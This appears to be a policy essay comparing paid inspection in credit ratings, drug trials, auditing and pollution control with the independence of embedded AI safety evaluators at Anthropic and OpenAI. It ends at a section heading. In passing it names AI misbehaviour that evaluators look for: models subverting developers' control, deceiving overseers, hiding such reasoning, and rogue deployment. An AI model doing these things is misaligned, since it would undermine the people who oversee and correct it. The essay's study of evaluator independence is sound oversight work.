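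The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The effect would be easy to miss in any single rating, but Jiang and colleagues found it only where S&P had a stronger motive to be generous, because the bond was likely to bring in a higher fee or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

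A higher rating may still be accurate, because an issuer that has a contract with an agency may show it confidential information showing that the company is sounder than outsiders think. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and supports this explanation. Agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors, and gave earlier warning of them. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to earn higher profits later.

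These two studies could both be right. If payment brought in better information, ratings could have become more accurate on average even while the agency favoured its most valuable customers. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but didn't default any less often, which is a reason to suspect favouritism, at least in long relationships. Investors seem to have noticed, since they would buy these companies' bonds only at a discount.

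The agencies' most notorious failure was in rating securities built from bundles of home loans. DeHaan's *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2016) recounts that the ratings greatly understated the risk of default before July 2007, and that the mass downgrades that followed set off fire sales. It adds that mistakes by the agencies' staff were at least partly to blame. The fees may therefore not explain all of the failure. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers because, even in these markets, better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years.

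That defence shows only that the agencies got the order right. Suppose an agency expects three groups of securities to default at rates of 1, 2 and 5 per cent, and the real rates turn out to be 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The agency ranked the groups correctly, but an investor who relied on its predicted rates could be ruined. Similarly, an AI evaluator could correctly identify the safer of two models when both are too dangerous to release.

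Going back to charging investors might not help much either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020), a draft paper, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher return. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an investor who wants a risky bond's high return also wants it to have a good rating.

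A rating agency's owners, as well as its customers, can influence its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to important companies in which these two had invested. Both agencies charged issuers by then, so the fee system alone can't explain the difference.

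### Drug trials and unpublished results

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the medical review described earlier, gives some evidence of why company-funded studies favour the sponsor's product. These studies did better than others at blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did. Some sponsors may therefore have run a sound trial and then described its results too favourably.

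The review covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. But its reviewers rated the evidence on results as only moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Comparisons between company-funded and other trials are also hard to interpret, because a company may pay to test only the drugs it already expects to work, or may test them against weak competing drugs.

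Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with that problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For instance, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across a large collection of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's money.

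All of these trials were double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which drug. Most of the difference came from which trials were published. A trial was more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and adding the unpublished trials shrank the difference. As far as Oostrom could observe, the sponsors weren't choosing easier patients or more flattering doses. A company that runs ten honest trials and publishes only the best six can mislead doctors without falsifying any data.

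In 2005 leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it, which makes a missing result easier to spot. The effect of sponsorship was smaller afterwards, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other transparency rules and attitudes were also changing, so registration may not explain the whole reduction.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. These percentages don't measure bias, since companies drop many unpromising drugs before a big trial, and doctors may cite successes more than failures.

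### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that Andersen's fees from Enron in 2000 were about $52 million, with about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

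Because Andersen also consulted for Enron, it was sometimes auditing its own advice. It helped Enron design a set of deals called the Raptors, in which specially created entities promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. But the entities owned little apart from Enron shares and rights to them, so they couldn't pay if Enron's share price fell far enough. Enron was in effect insuring itself, while its accounts showed the losses as covered.

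Andersen put Enron in its highest risk category for clients in 1999 and again in 2000. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, wrote in his notes for a February 1999 meeting with Enron directors that many of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". Another partner's lawyer later confirmed that Duncan had told the directors this, although Robert Jaedicke, the chairman of Enron's audit committee, didn't remember hearing it put that way.

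Fourteen senior Andersen partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed their worries about its accounts and decided to keep it. The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work. Investors knew nothing about these doubts. That autumn Andersen decided that the accounting it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and Enron had to cut its reported shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

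A committee of Enron's board found that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, and Andersen dismissed the committee's report as a "self-review" meant to protect Enron's leaders, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no and added that auditors who did so "would not last very long".

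The Enron case shows that an inspector can understand the danger, discuss it in private and still give the public a reassuring verdict. A single case can't show how often fees corrupt auditors, and this one doesn't separate the effect of the audit fee from that of the consulting work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and set up a nonprofit body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the American financial regulator also wanted companies to have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

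### Reputation and the law

Companies in most industries pay for their own inspections, usually without scandal. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The absence of scandal is only mildly reassuring, since a false report looks just like a true one until somebody repeats the test. But a paid inspector has something to lose by lying.

Suppose an inspector has N clients, each paying the same fee, and discovers that one of them is unsafe. If it reports this, it loses that client. If it lies, it keeps all its clients unless someone exposes the lie, in which case it loses them all. Its expected loss from lying is the probability of exposure multiplied by N fees, so it does better financially by being honest when that probability is greater than 1/N. This threshold is 2 per cent for an inspector with 50 clients and 25 per cent for one with four.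 An inspector with a single client has no financial reason to be honest, because reporting the problem would lose it all its business anyway.

Legal liability can keep an inspector honest even when it has few clients to lose. If the inspector with four clients also had to pay damages equal to 16 clients' fees when caught, honesty would be more profitable whenever the chance of exposure was above 5 per cent. The inspector would need enough money or insurance to pay the damages, and the same problem limits liability for AI companies.

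By this reasoning Andersen should have been very careful, because Enron provided well under 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, because their careers were tied to that one client. When the scandal broke, Andersen lost its clients, and in June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

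The US government sued the rating agency S&P in 2013, alleging that it had inflated ratings to protect its revenue, and S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. The settlement came eight years after the crash, too late to prevent the damage, though it may make rating agencies more careful in future.

Reputation had some value even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large inspectors, but think recent American experience shows that even there reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

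### What carries over to AI

An evaluator that relied on fees from frontier AI companies would have only a handful of possible clients, so by the simple calculation above, losing one over an honest report would cost it a large share of its income. Having few evaluators helps a little, since a company that dismissed one would have trouble finding another. But it also makes random assignment difficult. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants, whereas a team that tests a model's knowledge of virology can't easily replace one that tests whether a model deceives its overseers.

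AI evaluators also have no equivalent of Gujarat's limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air. Nobody has settled how much deception is too much, or how hard an evaluator must try to bring out a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it. If a second evaluator gets a worse result, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have used better prompts. Paying evaluators according to how closely their results agree, as the researchers did in Gujarat, could discourage them from trying new methods that would find more.

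AI models should be easier to recheck than chimney smoke in one respect, because smoke changes from day to day, whereas a company can keep an exact copy of a model and let somebody else run the same test on it months later. The obstacles are access, cost and confidentiality, and a regulator could address all three. Backchecks on a sample of tests therefore look possible, if the first evaluator records its methods in enough detail.

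Events won't reveal a bad AI evaluator as reliably as they reveal a bad bond-rating agency. Thousands of companies have issued bonds, and enough of them default to show whether the ratings were any good. Suppose an AI evaluator passes 50 models, saying that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, when the real figure is 1 per cent. Even with this tenfold error, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the models causes a catastrophe, which would leave the error undetected.

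The lesson from drug trials transfers more easily, and it applies no matter who pays for the testing. Before testing starts, an evaluator and a company can agree which tests to run and that the results will be published whatever they show. The company would then find it harder to publicise only the flattering results. A public record of the planned tests would also help outsiders notice if any were missing from the results.

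Evaluators will probably face more pressure if more depends on their findings. Gujarat's plants had good reason to want false reports, because the regulator could shut them down. An AI company that can legally release a model whatever the evaluator finds has less reason to pressure the evaluator, although it may still care about publicity. If a law required a passing result before release, a lenient evaluator could be worth billions of dollars to the company. The early record of paid AI evaluators would then be a poor guide to how they would behave, because little depended on their verdicts at the time.

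Even if a pool paid AI evaluators, a company could also refuse to let them test a model it hasn't released, unless the law forbids it. Gujarat's plants didn't have that power, because the High Court had made the audits compulsory and a plant that failed to submit one risked losing its water and electricity.

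## How independent are today's AI evaluators, paid and unpaid?

An AI company can have power over an evaluator it doesn't pay. The company decides whether to let the evaluator in, which models and documents it can study, which employees it can question and, in many cases, how much of its report the public can read. These decisions have mattered more since the autumn of 2026, when companies began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit some, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

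Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, six days later, and in October it gave METR a place in its offices. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their terms with those of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that does paid work for several AI companies but isn't an embedded evaluator.

| Evaluator | Who pays? | Who chose it? | Access | Right to publish | Other business with the company |
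|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free tokens | Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | Joint work on other projects |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to an employee's in the long run, less at first | More limited than METR's | Accenture sells services built on Claude |
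| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors; OpenAI gives free tokens | OpenAI | One large training run at first | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Earlier unpaid investigations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Fee, if any, not public; OpenAI supplies computing | OpenAI | Six staff for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not for being unfavourable | Earlier joint research |
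| Transluce at OpenAI | Fee, if any, not public; OpenAI supplies computing | OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, tests and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | None known |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Fee, if any, not public | OpenAI | "Deep access" to models during training | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI considered buying it |
| Epoch AI at several companies | Donors, and the companies for particular jobs | The company, if Epoch agrees | Depends on the job | Epoch seeks full editorial independence | Builds tests for companies whose models it assesses |

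### Who pays

METR has the strictest rule about money. It takes none from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts came to less than half of its funding. Barnes gave this as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's policy now is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any remaining ones in the relevant assessment.

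Anthropic pays Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors promised in their record six months. The companies described the money as an investment in building capacity, not as a fee, and didn't say how much of Anthropic's share would go to Accenture.

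It is less clear who pays OpenAI's assessors. METR declines the payment that OpenAI offers. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power they need for their tests. No public figures show whether Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire also gets a fee. The contracts may be one reason. A sample clause that OpenAI published in 2025 requires the assessor to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor that signed such a clause couldn't reveal its fee without OpenAI's permission.

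Epoch AI is more open about its income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and names the companies that have hired it, although it gives no prices for company work and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. OpenAI hired Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and hired it again in 2026 to audit the data. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic commissioned a small pilot for a new test in 2024. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, which is a good answer to the complaint about free-riding.

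Epoch was less open about FrontierMath at first. When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had done well on the problems, some of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the project and could see a large share of the questions and answers. Epoch later admitted that it should have told them sooner. The payment alone didn't make the test unfair, but people who wanted to write an independent test had no chance to object.

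Epoch also depends on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which has given it about $47.8 million since 2022. That is roughly 96 per cent of the listed donations with a published amount. Annoying Coefficient Giving would probably be riskier for Epoch than annoying any one of its AI clients.

### What the evaluator can see

METR works under the same rule about money at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has far more access at Anthropic. Its six staff there have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they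 would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the models' design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will usually try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

At OpenAI, METR will first look for misbehaviour in a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The run is OpenAI's largest so far, and METR can decide what to look for in it. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower. METR and OpenAI were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment.

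Apollo's agreement is narrow in a different way. Its team will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke a model into subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo will get training data, code and intermediate versions of models to test these claims. But its access covers only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, so it might never learn that a model had misbehaved the week before an agreed period began. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, though it agreed not to do so simply because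 the information was unfavourable.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees point out what evaluators have missed, Von Arx said, and none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

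An evaluator with a fixed list of questions can answer them very well but is less likely to discover that the company should have asked a different one. Anthropic says it wants embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has that job. Transluce comes closest, since its first assessment covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and in early 2027 it hopes to study how the results affect decisions to release a model.

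The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an unpaid evaluator can depend on the company. METR refused OpenAI's money, but OpenAI still decided how long the investigators could spend at its offices. They had two days at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators might have relied on the agents less if they had been able to stay for a month.

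A company can also decline to take part next time. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on internal models from four companies. If one of them had pulled out, METR would have lost a quarter of its subjects, just as an inspector with four paying clients loses a quarter of its income when one leaves. The threat is weaker now from a company that has publicly invited METR in, because the company would have to explain asking METR to leave. It could much more easily reduce the scope a little at each renewal.

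### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on AI company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests first. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job.

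Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who saw them happen may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules about what its staff may tell evaluators. Balesni said outside auditors were still bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access in the week of the dismissals, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. All three say the November agreements fall short of that promise.

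### Who decides what the public learns

Evaluators and companies have argued most about publication. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable, since rivals could use details of how a company trained its latest model, and some findings could help criminals. But the same details often bear on the model's risk. For instance, the amount of computing power in a training run is a commercial secret that also helps indicate how capable the model will be.

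Anthropic's agreement with METR protects METR's independence fairly well. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or Anthropic's conduct. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what it covered. In return, METR has to keep its six-person embedded team separate. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, so the team can't ask most of its colleagues to check a conclusion that rests on secret evidence.

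Anthropic gives most evaluators fewer rights than this. It is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators look into a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
3. Evaluators have similar rights to publish, plus access like an employee's.

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after seeing the review. A company has good reasons to limit a new partner's access and freedom at first, but under this arrangement Anthropic will decide whether to expand these permissions after learning what SecureBio thinks of its work. SecureBio therefore has some reason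 to be agreeable, whether or not Anthropic pays it. Anthropic could remove that incentive by fixing the date and conditions of the expansion in advance.

The contract clauses OpenAI published in 2025 were stricter than Anthropic's terms for METR. An assessor had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything a model produced before its public release counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but an assessor who disagreed with OpenAI about accuracy would still have needed its approval.

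Apollo's terms are better. It will publish two reports, and can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. However, OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, and outsiders would then have to trust Apollo. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model, and no document mentions it. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions, but not that there was a warning.

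The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar kind of control. According to the report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company approved which confidential details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. METR took no money for this work either, so no company could have paid for a more favourable verdict, but each could limit the evidence that readers saw.

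### Other business with the company

Accenture has much more at stake than an evaluation contract. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, the company would have to explain to its clients why it had been selling Claude to them. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited deals it had helped Enron design.

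Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI from day to day should help it spot problems that a research laboratory would miss. Accenture also has its own reasons to want Claude to be reliable, but like other customers it will care mostly about everyday errors.

Faculty, the part of Accenture that will do the work, is small enough for one client to matter a great deal. It had just over 400 AI specialists when Accenture announced the acquisition, and it was already working on safety for both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). If even a quarter of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Faculty, that would be about $125,000 per specialist. Losing that income would barely affect Accenture as a whole, but it would hurt Faculty, whose staff write the reports. The agreement isn't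 exclusive, so Faculty may depend less on Anthropic as it takes on similar work for other developers.

Goodfire is closer to a supplier than a watchdog. It makes tools for looking inside AI models, and its researchers will use them to watch OpenAI's training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and help fix it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, about four times its February valuation, according to a report by The Information summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers thought they could create more value by staying independent and selling their technology to several AI developers. That decision shows that OpenAI doesn't control Goodfire, but a company that plans to sell to all the big labs has good reason to stay on friendly terms with each of them.

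Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, so it owns a small part of an organisation that is working inside another frontier company, OpenAI. A stake that size is unlikely to give Anthropic much influence over a company worth more than $1 billion, but OpenAI might still reasonably ask who can see what Goodfire learns.

Epoch owns shares in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains on these shares would give it more money for research when its work matters most. This is a reasonable argument, since a boom in AI would give Epoch more to study. But Epoch measures AI progress, and owning the shares means it gains financially when investors become more optimistic about that progress, so it would look more neutral without them.

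### METR's ties to Anthropic

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports. Both sides can be right, because an investor in Anthropic need not be an AI company or an executive of one.

Some of METR's supporters have connections to Anthropic's shareholders. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as another. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has received most of its money from Tallinn. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, which bought Anthropic shares in 2024. METR's list of supporters doesn't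 include amounts or shareholdings, so the public can't work out how much of METR's income comes from people who would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

The personal ties mostly go back to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The Center's founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first members of the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, and left the trust in 2024. Coefficient Giving recommended about $1.5 million for the Center in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Coefficient Giving's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work at Anthropic. The money was for the whole Center, not just the team that became METR. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters today, though it doesn't name them all.

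These ties don't show that anyone has softened a report. A donor with shares would have a motive to want one softened. If a donor owned $1 billion of Anthropic stock and a harsh report lowered the price by 1 per cent, the donor would lose $10 million, about three-quarters of METR's income in 2024. But the donor could influence the report only if METR were afraid of losing the donation, and METR now has so many supporters that it finds it harder to hire researchers than to raise money. METR could show more convincingly that it doesn't depend on any one donor by publishing the size of its largest donations and asking those donors to declare any shares in the companies it assesses.

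METR's donors could also bias it in the other direction. They tend to give because they are worried about AI, and an alarming report may impress them more than a reassuring one. METR's findings in the Frontier Risk Report were mixed. It judged that a small rogue deployment was plausible but that a large one would be hard to hide.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the results were little evidence of the overall level of risk, because of the size of the sample, the wording and detail of the questions, and earlier METR research showing that people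 answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

A sceptic could reply that an evaluator can easily look independent by publishing a little criticism. METR faulted Anthropic's argument. That hurts a company less than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use, and Anthropic didn't have to change its plans in response. Outsiders also can't compare the published review with earlier drafts.

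The review is still some evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks METR is equally likely to be independent or under Anthropic's influence. The observer expects an independent METR to publish a review this critical 70 per cent of the time, and a METR under Anthropic's influence to do so 20 per cent of the time. After reading the review, the observer should put the chance that METR is independent at 78 per cent. Someone who thought the criticism was mostly for show would replace the 20 per cent with a figure closer to 70, which would make the review weaker evidence. A few more reviews like this would make it hard to maintain that the criticism is mostly for show.

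The best test would be to have a second evaluator, with different donors, review the same Anthropic report. Jiang and colleagues could detect the effect of fees on bond ratings because two agencies had rated the same bonds. If METR were regularly kinder to Anthropic than another competent reviewer, or harder on OpenAI, its critics would have a strong case. At present they can point to a list of connections, but METR's published record doesn't fit the accusation very well.

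### The researchers' conditions

On the day that Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As AFP reported, they set three minimum conditions:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.
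- The evaluator should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on what it finds.

| Evaluator | No ownership or control by a frontier company? | No other significant business? | No reward that depends on findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes | Yes; free tokens and joint research, but no sales | Yes |
| Accenture's Faculty | Yes | No | No sign of one, but the contract isn't public |
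| Apollo Research | Yes, as far as is known | None known | Yes, under OpenAI's general policy |
| Transluce | Yes, as far as is known | None known | Yes, under OpenAI's general policy |
| Goodfire | Mostly; Anthropic has a small stake | Probably not, since it sells tools to AI developers | Yes, under OpenAI's general policy |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Doubtful | No sign of one |

Accenture clearly fails the second condition. Goodfire probably fails it too, although OpenAI could say that Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers and shouldn't be judged as a watchdog. Epoch isn't an embedded evaluator, so the letter doesn't strictly apply to it. If it did, whether Epoch met the condition would depend largely on whether building a test for a company counts as "other" business or as part of evaluating that company.

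The letter doesn't rule out paid evaluation. An evaluator could charge an AI company $5 million for a report and meet all three conditions, as long as the fee didn't depend on its findings. But it might still worry that an unwelcome report would cost it next year's $5 million. The third condition would prohibit a bonus for a good result, but it wouldn't remove the hope of another contract, which was enough to corrupt the auditors in Gujarat. SecureBio's possible promotion at Anthropic is harder to judge, because better access is arguably a reward and Anthropic hasn't said whether that access will depend on the contents of the review.

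Anthropic's own standard is stricter in this respect. According to Clubic, it wants evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture as a whole can probably claim to meet that standard, because it has so many other clients. Faculty's claim is weaker, and will get weaker if most of its safety work comes from Anthropic. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, but it needs Anthropic's computers, offices and staff to do its work there. Any evaluator working inside a company would depend on it operationally to some extent.

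The three conditions also cover the evaluator but not the terms on which it works. METR meets them equally well at Anthropic and OpenAI, but has far more freedom at Anthropic. In October, METR suggested further terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These would help a reader judge a report from OpenAI's assessors more than a ban on payment would.

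Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI chose every embedded evaluator described here, including the one that takes no money from either company.

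## Can companies pay without choosing whom they pay?

A payment for evaluation involves four decisions: who contributes, who sets the amount, who picks the evaluator, and who can end the arrangement. Anthropic takes part in all four when it hires Accenture. American national banks must pay for their examiners, but they don't choose the examiners or set the fees. Under the designs below, AI companies would still pay but would lose some or all of the other three decisions.

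| Design | Who contributes? | Who sets the amount? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays arrangement | The company | The company and the evaluator | The company | Either side |
| AI Assessment Fund | Companies that join, and perhaps donors | A formula based on AI spending | The fund | Each company, for its own share |
| Statutory levy | Every company the law covers | A public body, with the government's approval | An independent body | The legislature |
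| Regulator's fee | Every company that needs the regulator's approval | The legislature, often after talks with the industry | The regulator, which uses its own staff | The legislature |
| Compulsory insurance | Every developer the law covers | The insurer | The insurer, which the company chooses | Either side, but the company must then find another insurer |

Random assignment is a way to pick evaluators but doesn't raise money, so it would have to be combined with a fund, a levy or a fee.

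### What Anthropic and AVERI recommend

Anthropic pays Accenture directly but favours a different system in the long run. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), it asks governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends financially on a particular developer. Until such funding exists, Anthropic will try different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

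Either government money from taxpayers or an industry fund paid for by AI companies would free evaluators from depending on Anthropic. The framework doesn't specify which to use or how much money to provide. It would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, but they would still choose which one unless the government stepped in. A compulsory industry fund would benefit Anthropic by making its rivals share a cost it now bears voluntarily, but that isn't a reason to reject the fund.

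AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, is more cautious. In its main paper on the subject, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list several alternatives to having the audited company pay: insurers, pools run by a regulator, industry levies, and business customers in sensitive sectors. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have reason to want accurate audits, and they expect that even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. But they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

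Business customers look like the weakest candidates on that list. A bank that has built its customer service around a model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe, just as some investors wanted generous ratings for high-yielding bonds. The tests customers paid for would also be mainly of everyday errors.

### An industry fund

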